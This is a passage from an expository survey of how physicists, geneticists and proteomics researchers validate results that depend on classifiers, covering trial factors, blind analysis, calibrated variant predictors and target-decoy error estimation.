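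Sometimes no control region covers the collisions that matter, so the background estimate depends on simulation. The highest-energy collisions, for example, are rare, and there may be no similar, signal-free collisions to compare them with. If the simulation is wrong for such collisions, a cut that selects them can produce a false excess, and more data will make it look more significant.

Another failure occurs when physicists train the classifier on the data they are searching. Some do this deliberately to avoid assuming what a new particle looks like, and public contests such as the LHC Olympics have tested these methods. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, distinguish a classifier trained on the data, which can learn the accidental clumps in it and then select them, from one fixed before anyone examines the data, which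 adds no bias of this kind.

The simplest remedy is to train on one half of the data and test on the other, but this wastes some of the data. Alternatively, physicists can run the entire procedure, including training, on simulated datasets without a signal and see how often it finds an excess as large as the one in the real data. For a five-sigma claim, they would have to retrain the classifier on about ten million such datasets, which Grosso and colleagues call prohibitive for most current models.

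### Blind analysis

Physicists can bias a search even without a classifier. If they see a small bump, they may adjust the cut until it grows, and find a sensible reason for each adjustment. In 1968 the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld wrote that "a little enthusiasm" was all it took to turn a fluctuation of two or three sigma into one of four or five.

In a blind analysis, physicists develop the classifier, the cut and the method of estimating the background on simulation and control regions, and they don't look at the data in the selected region until all three are fixed. When they are measuring a quantity rather than searching for a signal, they can add a secret offset to the result and remove it at the end. Gravitational-wave teams have gone further and secretly inserted fake signals into their data.

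Blinding stops researchers from steering an analysis towards the result they want, but it doesn't fix a background estimate that was wrong from the start. If someone finds a mistake after seeing the result, deciding whether to correct it is awkward, because the people making the decision know how the correction will change the result. Grosso and colleagues leave open whether analyses done without blinding should face a stricter threshold.

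### Where five sigma comes from

In the 1960s physicists looked for new particles as bumps in histograms, and Rosenfeld estimated that they were producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Chance produces a four-sigma bump about once in 32,000 tries, so physicists should have expected about three a year, and many of the particles announced at the time did fail to reappear. A five-sigma bump would occur by chance only about once in 35 years. Rosenfeld advised theorists to wait for nearly five sigma.

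People were also poor at judging which bumps in a histogram were significant. Gerald Lynch, a physicist at Berkeley, wrote a program that hid an experimenter's real histogram among a hundred simulated ones drawn from a smooth curve. The first experimenter to try it picked two of the simulated histograms as significant and dismissed the rest, including his own.

Physicists can now calculate this correction for an individual search. They calculate a bump's local significance as if they had chosen its mass in advance, while its global significance allows for every mass at which they might have found one. They call the difference the look-elsewhere effect and the ratio of the corresponding p-values the trial factor.

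Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, found a cheap way to estimate it. Physicists simulate about 100 datasets without a signal and plot how strongly each one suggests a particle at every mass. They count how often the curve rises through a low level, which happens several times in almost every dataset. The mathematics of random curves then tells them how often it would rise through a much higher one. For a search over a single mass the result is approximately

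trial factor ≈ 1 + N √(π/2) Z

where N is roughly the number of independent places to look and Z is the local significance. In their example N is 5.6, so a five-sigma bump has a trial factor of about 36 and a global significance of about 4.3 sigma.

In 2012 ATLAS reported the Higgs boson at a local significance of 5.9 sigma, or 5.1 sigma globally after accounting for the search across masses from 110 to 600 GeV (the unit in which physicists give particle masses). The difference corresponds to a trial factor of about 100. CMS reported a local significance of 5.0 sigma, with a trial factor of about 12 over its narrower mass range.

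The range and the number of analyses to include are both partly matters of judgment. A student might count one histogram, while the head of the laboratory could reasonably count every search at every experiment. In practice, physicists correct for the search they are publishing and rely on the high threshold to cover the rest. Outsiders who analyse published data have even more freedom. One group claimed evidence for a particle at about 151 GeV and used a trial factor of 5. *Comment on "Accumulating Evidence for the Associate Production of a Neutral Scalar with Mass around 151 GeV"* (2021) recalculated the factor as about 12, which left a global significance of about 3.5 sigma. The comment adds that nobody can correct for choices the group may have made after seeing the data.

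### Objections to a single threshold

*Higgs in a box* (2022) explains that the 1-in-3.5-million figure for five sigma is the chance of so large an excess if there is no new particle, not the chance that there is no new particle. To calculate the second chance, physicists would need a base rate, as astronomers do when they calculate the 99% for a planet, but nobody knows the base rate for new laws of physics.

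Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, argues against using one threshold for everything. Some experiments measure a single predicted quantity, so it makes no sense to hold them to a stricter threshold to allow for other people's searches. Some claims are also far more surprising than others, so he suggests three sigma for single top quarks, which theory firmly predicted, five for the Higgs boson, seven for supersymmetric particles, and more than eight for neutrinos that travel faster than light. He offers these numbers to start a discussion, and they apply after an attempt to correct for searching in many places.

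Lyons also points out that a high threshold protects poorly against underestimated errors. If uncertainty about the detector or the background dominates a five-sigma result and is twice as large as the team thought, the result is really 2.5 sigma, and a chance excess is about 20,000 times more probable. He passes on a suggestion from the physicist Robert Cousins that teams calculate how much larger their uncertainties must be to bring a result down to five sigma, and then ask whether errors of that size are plausible.

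A fixed threshold can even point the wrong way. In an example from Lyons, known physics predicts 1 event and a new theory predicts 10. An experiment sees 10, which is 5.2 sigma, and the data favour the new theory by about a million to one. With ten times as much data, the predictions are 10 and 100. This time the experiment sees 31, which is 5.3 sigma. But 31 is so far below 100 that the data now favour known physics by about 100 million to one. Both results pass the threshold, and only the first supports the theory. (In the second case, the likeliest explanation may be something that neither theory includes.)

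In *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, Cousins (2013) agrees that a universal threshold would be wrong, but doubts that experienced physicists use one. He thinks they informally consider how plausible the claim was beforehand, how large the effect is and how serious a mistake would be.

According to *Signal Significance in Particle Physics*, the two experiments that discovered the top quark in 1995 had results with chance probabilities of one and two in a million, or about 4.8 and 4.6 sigma, and both claimed to have observed it. In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported faster-than-light neutrinos at about six sigma, but most physicists suspected a fault in the equipment, and the team later found a badly connected cable.

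Informal judgment is hard for outsiders to check, though, and in November 2026 Grosso and colleagues, including Lyons, proposed explicit rules. New physics would need five sigma after correcting for searching within the analysis. Processes that established theory already predicts would need 3.5 sigma. A search for anything unusual could flag an anomaly at three sigma, but someone would then have to confirm it on fresh data at the full standard. Under the first rule, CMS would have needed a local significance, meaning the significance before the correction, of about 5.5 sigma to announce the Higgs boson, and it had 5.0. These rules are recommendations for discussion, and the field has not adopted them.

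For the flagging stage, they also suggest controlling the false discovery rate, as geneticists do. They simulated a search through 50 types of collision, ten of which contained a signal. With the usual strict correction, they found 3.4 of the ten on average. Controlling the false discovery rate raised this to 4.9, and about 4% of the types selected were false leads. This method is a good choice if somebody will check every lead, but not if the list itself is announced as the result.

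### Single top quarks at the Tevatron

The observation of single top quarks in 2009 shows how much physicists can gain from classifiers and how a real analysis departs from the ideal. Top quarks usually appear in pairs, but theory predicted that the Tevatron, a collider near Chicago, would sometimes produce one alone. Its two experiments, CDF and D0, each selected a few thousand promising collisions. The number of single top quarks they expected was smaller than the uncertainty in the number of background collisions (*Review of Physics Results from the Tevatron*, 2014), so simply counting collisions could not have worked.

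Each team therefore scored collisions in several ways. Both teams trained decision trees and neural networks, and also calculated explicitly, without a trained classifier, how probable each collision was under each theory. The scores were 60–90% correlated, according to *Single top quark production at the Tevatron* (2010), so combining them still added some information. The teams then compared the distribution of the combined score with the distribution they expected. The many low-scoring collisions helped determine the background, and the signal stood out among the few high-scoring ones.

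D0 and CDF both reached 5.0 sigma. *Observation of Single Top Quark Production at the Tevatron* (Heinson, 2009) gives their measured production rates as 3.94 ± 0.88 picobarns for D0 and about 2.3 (+0.6, −0.5) picobarns for CDF. The two rates differ by about one and a half times their combined uncertainty, and both are consistent with theory.

This method offers less protection than a count with a control region on either side, because the expected distribution of background at high scores came largely from simulation. *Observation of Single Top Quark Production with the D0 Detector* (2009) reports that D0 reduced the risk by checking its combined score in two other samples. Agreement between two detectors is better evidence, although the teams used similar simulations. The claim is also more credible because theory predicted the process, which is why Lyons would have accepted three sigma.

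### Neutrinos from the Milky Way

IceCube, a detector made of light sensors in a cubic kilometre of Antarctic ice, has a far worse background. It records about 2,700 events per second, nearly all caused by particles from the Earth's atmosphere. *Observation of high-energy neutrinos from the Galactic plane* (2023) estimates that background events outnumber neutrinos from space by roughly 100 million to one. At that ratio, about two of the 230 million events recorded each day are neutrinos from space.

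The team used neural networks to pick out cascades, the roughly round flashes that some neutrinos produce, and to help estimate their directions. The networks kept more than 20 times as many events as the earlier selection, which had found 1,980 in seven years. The classifier discarded almost all of the original background, but 87% of the events that passed were still background neutrinos made in the atmosphere.

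The claim therefore depends on where the events came from. As the Earth turns, the detector at the South Pole sweeps evenly around the sky, so the atmospheric background should not vary along the direction of the sweep. By randomly shuffling the events' positions along that direction, the team could make artificial skies from real data, with the same events but no Milky Way. They compared the real sky with maps of where the galaxy should produce neutrinos, and the collaboration's conference report of the same name (2023) gives the result as 4.5 sigma. If the networks accept too many atmospheric particles or estimate directions poorly, the galaxy's signal becomes fainter or more blurred. Neither error would concentrate events along the Milky Way, unless it somehow depended on position in the sky and not just in the detector.

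The collaboration called this an observation although it fell short of five sigma. Theory had long predicted the signal, since cosmic rays strike gas throughout the galaxy, and gamma-ray telescopes had already seen light from the same collisions. But the team could not identify which objects the neutrinos came from. *Searches for Galactic Neutrinos with the IceCube Neutrino observatory* (2024) lists significances of only 0.6 and 0.1 sigma for the most promising single points in the northern and southern sky.

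### When the network supplies the likelihood

In the newest LHC analyses, the classifier is no longer separate from the claim. Counting events above a minimum score throws information away, because a collision that barely passes counts as much as one that looks exactly like the signal. Neural simulation-based inference avoids this by using each collision's score directly. If a network trained on equal amounts of two types of collision gives a score s, and the score is accurate, then

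r = s / (1 − s)

is the likelihood ratio, which tells how much more probable such a collision is under one hypothesis than under the other. A score of 0.8 gives a ratio of 4. Physicists multiply the ratios for all the collisions to compare the hypotheses on the whole dataset.

Errors in the ratios also multiply, so if every ratio were 1% too high, the product for 500 collisions would be about 145 times too high. The ATLAS Collaboration therefore treats accurate ratios as essential here, whereas an ordinary count needs only a useful ranking.

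ATLAS used the method to study Higgs bosons with far more than their usual mass, which quantum physics allows for an instant. It studied decays in which the Higgs boson produces two Z bosons, which then decay into four electrons or muons. Other processes produce the same particles, and their quantum interference with the Higgs signal changes the pattern of collisions as the signal grows stronger, so no single score is best for every signal strength.

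The ATLAS Collaboration's *Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production in the H\*→ZZ→4ℓ decay channel* (2024) still begins in the traditional way, with one network that splits the collisions into a signal region and a control region. The control region helps determine the amount of the main background. In the signal region, between 100 and 700 networks estimate the ratio for each physical process from 14 measurements of the collision. ATLAS averages their outputs and never tests a network on simulated collisions it was trained on.

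An earlier ATLAS analysis of the same data used histograms and had an expected significance of 0.5 sigma, which the new method raised to 1.3. The observed significance was 2.5 sigma. Combining the result with another decay channel gave 3.7 sigma, against an expected 2.4. The method accounts for the rise from 0.5 to 1.3, and the rest of the observed significance probably includes some luck. ATLAS describes the result as evidence, not a discovery.

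ATLAS checks the ratios in several ways:

- It checks on simulated collisions that the scores are calibrated.
- It weights collisions of one type by their estimated ratios, which should make them look like the other type, including in measurements that the networks never received.
- It trains a second classifier to tell the weighted collisions from real examples of the other type (also simulated). In the Higgs measurement, this classifier could not separate them.
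- It looks at how much the networks disagree about a particular collision, which shows where they had too few examples.

These tests are good at detecting a network that has learned the simulation badly, but they cannot detect errors in the simulation itself. To address those errors, ATLAS has to compare predictions with real data in control regions and let the fit vary the uncertain parts of the simulation. Both steps are standard in older analyses, but here the assumptions affect every individual ratio and are harder to inspect.

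According to Galli (2026), in *Status and Prospects of the HEP Statistical Inference Ecosystem*, both ATLAS and CMS had published analyses of this general kind by 2026. Benevedes, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Neural Simulation-Based Inference for Robust Applications and Limited-Budget Scenarios*, propose a partial return to the earlier approach. Their network sorts collisions into a few dozen categories, chosen to be as informative as possible, and physicists count the collisions in each. In their tests on simulated data, this method lost very little sensitivity. A badly trained network would again choose unhelpful categories, but the statistics would still be valid as long as the predicted count in each category is right.

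### Supernovae without individual certificates

The Dark Energy Survey, which mapped part of the southern sky, also uses classifier scores directly, but it explicitly allows for some objects being misclassified. Astronomers measure the expansion of the universe with type Ia supernovae, exploding stars that all have nearly the same true brightness, so how bright they appear shows how far away they are. Astronomers normally confirm a supernova's type by taking its spectrum, but the survey found too many to do this for each one, so it classified them by how their brightness changed over time. Its main analysis, *The Dark Energy Survey* (2024), used 1,829 supernovae.

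A neural network called SuperNNova gives each object a probability P of being type Ia. The survey doesn't then accept or reject the object on that basis. It fits the whole sample with a formula that includes both possibilities for each one:

likelihood = P × (likelihood if type Ia) + (1 − P) × (likelihood if something else)

The fit also adjusts the overall amount of contamination. The survey's paper on systematic errors, *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program* (2024), describes how an object's distance provides further evidence about its type. An object much too faint for a type Ia supernova at its distance is more likely to be something else. The survey combines this evidence with the network's score to estimate the probability that the object is a type Ia supernova. It then divides the object's distance uncertainty by the square root of that probability, so doubtful objects stay in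 the sample but have little influence. An object with a probability of 25% gets twice the normal uncertainty, and one with 1% gets ten times.

Modelling the contamination works better than demanding a high score. *Measuring the Properties of Dark Energy with Photometrically Classified Pan-STARRS Supernovae* (2016) tested both approaches on 25 simulated samples of 1,000 supernovae from another survey. The aim was to measure w, which describes how dark energy behaves and equals −1 if its density never changes. Keeping only high-scoring supernovae produced samples that were more than 97% pure but shifted w by −0.025, about half the statistical uncertainty. Modelling the contamination reduced the shift to −0.005. Even a few contaminants bias w because most other supernovae are fainter than type Ia, so their distances are mostly overestimated.

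Both approaches depend on knowing what the contaminating supernovae look like. The Dark Energy Survey tested this dependence in an earlier study, *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program* (2021), by changing the assumed contaminants in its simulations. The contamination varied between 0.8% and 3.5%, and the resulting uncertainty on w was at most 0.004, about a tenth of the 0.039 expected from the limited number of supernovae.

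## How genomics treats variants, sequencing calls and viruses identified by software

Geneticists and virologists rely on software to decide whether a gene variant causes disease, whether the variant is really in the patient's DNA, and whether a virus known only from its sequence exists.

### Whether a variant causes disease

A missense variant is a one-letter change in a gene that swaps one amino acid for another in the resulting protein. Most rare missense variants are harmless. In 2015 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) published rules for finding the harmful ones. A laboratory rates each piece of evidence, such as whether relatives with the disease carry the variant, as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong. It then classifies the variant as benign, likely benign, uncertain, likely pathogenic or pathogenic.

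Under these rules, computer predictions could count only as supporting evidence, and only if several programs agreed. Pejaver and colleagues point out that agreement often meant little, because many of the programs overlap. Laboratories also defined agreement differently, and a barely positive prediction received the same weight as an extreme one.

In 2018 Tavtigian and colleagues showed that the rules fit Bayes' rule fairly well if each rating is treated as a likelihood ratio. They assumed a base rate of 10% and set the ratio for very strong evidence at 350. The ratio is the square root of 350 for strong evidence, the fourth root for moderate evidence and the eighth root for supporting evidence. A later version replaced the ratios with points, each of which multiplies the odds by 2.08.

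| Evidence | Points | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1 | 2.08 | 18.8% |
| Moderate | 2 | 4.33 | 32.5% |
| Strong | 4 | 18.7 | 67.5% |
| Very strong | 8 | 350 | 97.5% |

A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Strong evidence multiplies those odds by 18.7, giving about 2.1 to 1, or a probability of 67.5%. A laboratory needs a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, to call a variant likely pathogenic. Reaching those odds from the base rate means multiplying by 81, which corresponds to six points. Laner's *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification* classifies variants with 0 to 5 points as uncertain, 6 to 9 as likely pathogenic, and 10 or more as pathogenic. A variant with strong evidence from a predictor and no other evidence is therefore still uncertain.

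The 10% base rate came from experience with the BRCA genes, in which harmful variants cause breast and ovarian cancer. *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects* uses a much lower rate for screening apparently healthy people, in whom at most 1.5% of missense variants may cause disease. When the base rate is lower, evidence has to be stronger to get the same rating. At the 4.41% that Pejaver and colleagues estimated, evidence needs a ratio of about 33.5 instead of 18.7 to be rated strong, and it then raises the probability to about 61%.

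### Local calibration and AlphaMissense

To determine which rating each score should get, Pejaver and colleagues took 11,834 missense variants from ClinVar, a public database where laboratories share their classifications. They removed variants used to train the predictors where the training lists were available.

In local calibration, the researchers take a narrow window around each score and widen it until it holds at least 100 labelled variants and a minimum share of the rare variants found in the general population. They then compare the pathogenic and benign variants inside the window and adjust for the base rate. Measuring how often the predictor is right above a single cutoff, such as 0.9, would be simpler, but it would credit a variant that scores 0.90 with the accuracy of predictions at 0.99. Efron described the same problem with lists of discoveries.

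Suppose the window around 0.95 contains 2% of pathogenic variants and 0.05% of benign ones. The likelihood ratio is 40, so a score of 0.95 counts as strong evidence. The researchers repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamplings of the data and set each threshold at the cautious end of the results. Four of the 13 predictors they tested could give strong evidence that a variant is pathogenic.

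In *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*, Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to three newer predictors, all of which could provide strong evidence. One of them, AlphaMissense, is a neural network from Google DeepMind that scores variants from 0 to 1. Its scores count as supporting evidence from 0.792, moderate evidence from 0.906 and strong evidence from 0.990.

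A score at DeepMind's recommended cutoff for AlphaMissense, 0.564, earns no points. DeepMind chose the cutoff for its accuracy on labelled ClinVar variants, where harmful variants make up far more than 4.41% of the total. DeepMind also announced that AlphaMissense classified 32% of all possible missense variants as "likely pathogenic". Bergquist and colleagues object to the term, which in a clinic means at least a 90% probability that the variant is harmful, based on several kinds of evidence.

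They checked the new thresholds on variants added to ClinVar later. At each level, the three predictors did at least as well as the rating requires, though few variants scored high enough to test the top level thoroughly. The new predictors were at most modestly better than the best older ones.

### What patients' genomes look like under the new thresholds

After 2022, some users worried that too many variants were receiving strong evidence of causing disease. In *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations*, Stenton, Pejaver and colleagues (2024) examined the genomes of 300 patients with suspected rare diseases. The median patient had 75.5 rare missense variants in genes known to cause disease. With each of the four predictors, a median of one variant per patient received strong evidence of causing disease, and another three to five received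 moderate evidence. More than half of the variants received evidence of being harmless.

One strong variant per patient is few enough to investigate, but it does not establish a diagnosis. Many of the higher-scoring variants were in genes for recessive diseases, which develop only if both copies of the gene are faulty, so a person with one such variant may be a healthy carrier. Depending on the predictor, 54–72% of the strong variants already had a classification in ClinVar. Laboratories had listed 12–29% of these as pathogenic or likely pathogenic and 7–10% as benign or likely benign. Nearly all the rest were uncertain or disputed.

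The thresholds apply only to genes known to cause disease. Across all genes, the base rate falls to about 1%, so a likelihood ratio of 33.5 gives a probability of only 25%. Stenton and colleagues found about 2.6 times as many strong scores when they ran the predictors on every gene.

Disease genes also differ from one another. Chen, Fayer and colleagues (2026), in *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors*, estimated separate base rates for 648 genes, ranging from nearly zero to 32.2%. In MSH2, a gene linked to hereditary bowel cancer, the general thresholds for the predictor REVEL gave points in the correct direction to only 53% of variants with a known effect, compared with 93% for thresholds fitted to that gene. Only 132 genes had enough known variants for this approach, so for most others the team pooled variants from parts of proteins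 on which the predictors behave similarly.

A rating of strong is thus an average over many genes, and the probability for one variant can be well above or below 61%. The points scheme reduces the harm from this variation, because a laboratory needs other evidence before it can call the variant likely pathogenic. Doctors do not use uncertain variants to guide treatment. *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026) reports that 75–95% of the uncertain variants that laboratories reclassify move towards benign.

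### Counting the same evidence twice

Adding up points assumes that each piece of evidence is independent, and a predictor can easily break that assumption. If it already takes account of how rare a variant is, a laboratory that adds separate points for rarity counts the same fact twice. Pejaver and colleagues therefore did not calibrate predictors that use population frequency. The combined evidence from a prediction and a variant's location in a critical part of the protein is also capped at strong.

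Laboratories are also supposed to choose one predictor before they see any scores. Otherwise they could run several and report whichever score suited them best, much as physicists without a blind analysis could adjust their selection criteria until an apparent signal grew.

A slower problem, called label circularity, affects the labels in ClinVar. Suppose a variant has two points of evidence from patients and their families, which leaves it classified as uncertain, with a 32.5% probability of being pathogenic. A strong prediction adds four points, so the laboratory lists the variant as likely pathogenic. The next team to test the predictor against ClinVar counts this variant as a success, although its label came largely from the predictor. Predictors later trained on such labels will also learn the old predictor's mistakes.

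Removing the variants a predictor trained on does not solve this, because its predictions can also influence the labels of the variants that remain. Pejaver and colleagues assumed that predictions had little influence on the labels they used. That was reasonable for data from 2019, when a prediction could contribute one point. Since 2022 it can contribute four, so the assumption is weaker for recent labels. Stenton and colleagues ask laboratories to record which predictor and version they used, which would at least let later researchers exclude the affected variants.

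AlphaMissense was not trained on ClinVar labels, but its clinical thresholds are based on them, so it avoids only part of the problem. Livesey and Marsh (2025), in *Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays is reflective of clinical classification*, test predictors against laboratory experiments that measure the effects of many variants at once, and no predictor influences those results. However, damage to a protein in the laboratory does not always cause disease in a person.

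### Version 4 of the rules

A revised standard, version 4, will use points throughout, but ACMG and its partners had not published a final version by autumn 2026. The third phase of the version 4 pilot opened on 14 July, according to *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* from ClinGen, a US-funded programme that sets standards for clinical genetics. In October, the calculator that laboratories use in the pilot still carried a ClinGen notice that the framework was a draft and not for clinical use.

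ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*, a draft description of the data format, describes caps that limit computational evidence. Laboratories add up the points within each category, cap the total at a maximum and round down. Predictions share a category with laboratory experiments on the protein, so one cap applies to their combined points. ClinGen was still changing some of the caps in July, so the final limits may differ.

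In other respects the draft may give predictions more influence. The 2015 rules required at least two pieces of evidence to classify a variant as likely pathogenic. After a ClinGen workshop in 2025, the software company Zifo reported in its *ACMG V4 Draft preview* that under the draft, one type of evidence could be enough.

An early pilot suggests that a laboratory could call a variant likely pathogenic without a patient's history or an experiment on that variant. In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues gave laboratories 30 variants to classify. One missense variant, described as having "Predict data only", was expected to receive eight points, and all 25 classifications of it were likely pathogenic. The best predictors give at most four points, so the rest probably came from other known variants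 at or near the same position, which the pilot calculator also takes into account. Accepting such a classification would bring clinical genetics closer to astronomy, where astronomers accept a planet on a computed probability.

### Whether a sequencing call is real

Most sequencing machines read DNA in short fragments. Software compares the fragments with a reference genome and reports, or "calls", the differences. False calls, which report variants the patient does not have, tend to occur where few fragments cover a position, where the sequence repeats, or where the genome contains a near-identical copy of the gene. Laboratories traditionally checked important calls by Sanger sequencing, an older method that reads one chosen stretch of DNA at a time. The 2013 standard from the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) recommended such a check for diagnostic results.

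Sanger sequencing, the older method, also makes mistakes. In 2016 Beck and colleagues used it to check more than 5,800 variant calls, and it failed to find the variant in 19 cases. When they redesigned the test for those 19, it found 17 of the variants, so a single Sanger test was more likely to reject a real variant than to detect a false one.

Several teams have trained classifiers to decide which calls can skip the Sanger check. The classifiers use quality measurements such as the number of fragments covering the position. In 2018 van den Akker and colleagues tested a model on 7,179 calls with known Sanger results. It rated 6,622 as high confidence, and all of them were real. Of the 557 low-confidence calls, 513 were false. Finding no errors in 6,622 high-confidence calls means, with 95% confidence, that the error rate for calls of this kind is below about 1 in 2,200.

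Lincoln and colleagues used far more data in 2019: about 200,000 checked calls from two laboratories, including 1,662 false ones. Their criteria flagged every false call for confirmation, though the data were consistent with a true detection rate as low as 98.5%, depending on the type of variant. Criteria from earlier, smaller studies missed some of the false calls, which is a good reason for a laboratory to test another's thresholds on its own equipment before adopting them.

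In 2021 Holt and colleagues trained models on five reference genomes whose variants are well established. The models identified 99.5% of the false calls and, in clinical use, reduced Sanger testing by 71%. The reduction came from findings that were neither the main result nor grounds for treatment, so the laboratory still used Sanger testing where a mistake would do the most harm.

ACMG's revised 2021 guidance lets laboratories decide which calls need confirmation if their own validation data support the policy. In 2023, AMP and the National Society of Genetic Counselors published joint recommendations to make these policies more consistent.

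This use of a classifier is unusually well supported, because laboratories had already run the independent test on many thousands of calls. Its remaining weakness is errors that leave no trace in the sequencing data. If someone swaps two patients' tubes, the calls may be of perfect quality but belong to the wrong person. A second test on a fresh sample can catch the swap.

### Whether a virus exists

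Virologists used to classify a virus only after they had grown it or studied its biology in a host. The International Committee on Taxonomy of Viruses (ICTV), which keeps the official list of virus species, now also accepts viruses known only from their sequences. Experts worked out the case for this at a workshop in 2016, and Simmonds and colleagues published it in 2017 with the committee's endorsement. They argued mainly that viruses nobody has grown vastly outnumber the rest, and that a genome contains enough information to place a virus among its relatives.

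The International Committee on Taxonomy of Viruses does not accept a new virus species on a classifier's score alone. Even if a classifier found the sequence, specialists need a complete or nearly complete set of the virus's genes, which they compare with the genes of known viruses before proposing a new species.

The virus crAssphage shows that this kind of inference can work. In 2014 researchers pieced together its genome from DNA in human faeces, using conventional assembly software rather than a trained classifier. They predicted that it infected Bacteroides, a common group of gut bacteria. In 2018 another team grew a related virus in a bacterium from that group.

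The virologist Marc van Regenmortel opposed the change, arguing in 2019 that virologists should stop assigning such sequences to species because a sequence alone does not reveal how a virus behaves. His objection is partly about what a species is, so more accurate software would not resolve it.

Contamination is a more practical danger. In 2013 researchers reported a new virus in Chinese patients with unexplained hepatitis. Another team soon traced its DNA to the silica columns in a laboratory kit for extracting genetic material. The sequence probably came from a real virus, but not one that had infected the patients. A classifier that uses only the sequence cannot detect this kind of mistake.

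### The LucaProt viruses

The 161,979 putative species of RNA virus come from a 2024 paper by Hou and colleagues, who searched 10,487 RNA samples from environments around the world for RNA-dependent RNA polymerase, the enzyme RNA viruses use to copy their genomes. Conventional programs find this enzyme by comparing sequences with known examples and can miss very distant relatives. LucaProt also uses information about the protein's likely shape, which can stay similar after the sequence has changed so much that it is hard to recognize.

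In the developers' test, LucaProt misidentified about 0.014% of other proteins as viral enzymes and missed about 1.7% of the real ones. At that rate, every 100 million non-viral proteins would produce about 14,000 false hits, and the team searched hundreds of millions. The real number could be higher or lower, since proteins from a hot spring may not resemble those in the test. The team's findings therefore depend heavily on the other checks.

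The most convincing check used a different physical property: whether the sequences also appeared in DNA. A cell's genes are present in its DNA, whereas most RNA viruses have no DNA version of their genes. Hou and colleagues extracted both DNA and RNA from some of their samples and found the supposed viruses' sequences only in the RNA. They confirmed some of these with a separate laboratory test. This counts as an independent measurement for the viruses they tested and makes the other viruses in the same groups more credible, but it does not measure how many of the 161,979 are false.

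The total also overstates how much was new, since only about 70,500 of the viruses were previously unknown, according to *Nature*'s news report. In 2022 the Serratus project had already reported about 132,000 new RNA viruses using conventional sequence comparison, so most of the recent growth in the number of known viruses does not depend on trained classifiers.

False entries matter most in the most unusual groups of viruses, where the classifier contributes the most but few known relatives exist to support its findings. The International Committee on Taxonomy of Viruses (ICTV) officially listed about 16,000 species in early 2025, roughly a tenth of the number in the LucaProt paper. Specialists must propose a species and the committee must approve it before it is added to the list.

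## Tests with planted answers

Hou and colleagues estimated LucaProt's error rate by running it on proteins they had already identified. In a stricter test, researchers mix known cases, unlabelled, with the unknown ones that a tool will analyse, and count how many of the known cases it gets wrong. They can then estimate the errors in a list even if nobody can check its real entries. Scientists who identify proteins have studied such tests especially closely, because they use planted cases to set the error limit for most of their results.

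### Matching spectra to peptides

To identify the proteins in a blood or tissue sample, scientists cut them into short chains of amino acids called peptides. A mass spectrometer weighs each peptide, breaks it up and weighs the pieces, which gives a spectrum of fragment masses. A program then searches a database, such as all the peptides human proteins could produce, for the peptide whose expected fragments best match the spectrum, and scores the match.

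The program finds a best match for almost every spectrum, even if the spectrum is mostly noise or the real peptide is missing from the database. A large experiment can yield 100,000 peptides, which is too many to check individually, so scientists have to estimate how many are wrong.

### Target-decoy competition

They do this by adding fake peptides to the database. For every real peptide, or target, they make a decoy by reversing or shuffling its amino acids, so that PEPTIDE might become PTIDEPE. The decoy weighs the same as the target but should not occur in the sample. The program searches targets and decoys together and assigns each spectrum to the peptide that matches it best.

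This method relies on the equal-chance assumption, which is that a wrong match is as likely to land on a decoy as on a target. If that is true, the number of decoys above a given score is about the same as the number of wrong targets above it. With D decoys and T targets above the cutoff, the estimate is

estimated FDR = (D + 1) / T

Nine decoys and 1,000 targets give an estimated FDR of 1%. The program lowers the cutoff as far as it can while keeping the estimate within the chosen limit, then discards the decoys and reports the targets. Wen and colleagues note that this rule provably controls the FDR if every wrong match has at least an even chance of being a decoy, regardless of its score and the outcomes of the other matches. The scores don't have to be probabilities, and they can come from an explicit formula or a trained classifier.

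The equal-chance assumption can fail when two peptides closely resemble each other, for example because they come from related proteins that differ by one amino acid. A spectrum from one can easily match the other by mistake, but it is much less likely to match a shuffled version. Danilova, Voronkova and colleagues argue in *Bias in False Discovery Rate Estimation in Mass-Spectrometry-Based Peptide Identification* (2022) that even popular methods often violate the assumption.

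In 2017 Kong and colleagues, who developed the search program MSFragger, ran spectra of chemically modified peptides through a search that could not find modified peptides. Every match should have been wrong, with targets and decoys about equally common, but targets outnumbered decoys by six to one for one modification and nine to one for another. Freestone, Noble and Keich (2024), in *Re-investigating the correctness of decoy-based false discovery rate control*, repeated the analysis and found that only 55.5% and 53.2% of the matches were targets. Part of the remaining imbalance came from spectra that mixed fragments of two peptides, for which two different matches can both be right. Even a target share of 55.5% would raise the true error in a list from an estimated 1% to only about 1.25%.

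### How Percolator's training spoiled the count

Scientists usually pass the matches to a classifier such as Percolator instead of relying on the search program's own score. The classifier combines several measures of quality into a better score, so it finds more peptides at the same error limit. According to *Rescoring Peptide Spectrum Matches*, Percolator trains a new model on every dataset because the features that separate right matches from wrong ones vary between laboratories. It uses the decoys as examples of wrong matches and high-scoring targets as examples of right ones.

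The decoys are then used both to train the classifier and to estimate its error, and these uses conflict. Training lowers the scores of the decoys in the training data more than those of wrong targets, some of which are among the examples of right matches. If 4,000 targets pass the cutoff after training, 80 of them wrong, but only 39 decoys pass, the estimated error is 1% and the real error is 2%.

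Percolator's developers tried to prevent this by splitting the spectra into three parts, training on two and scoring the third. But one peptide often produces several spectra, and these can end up in both the training and the scoring parts. This leakage gets worse when scientists analyse repeated runs of an experiment together.

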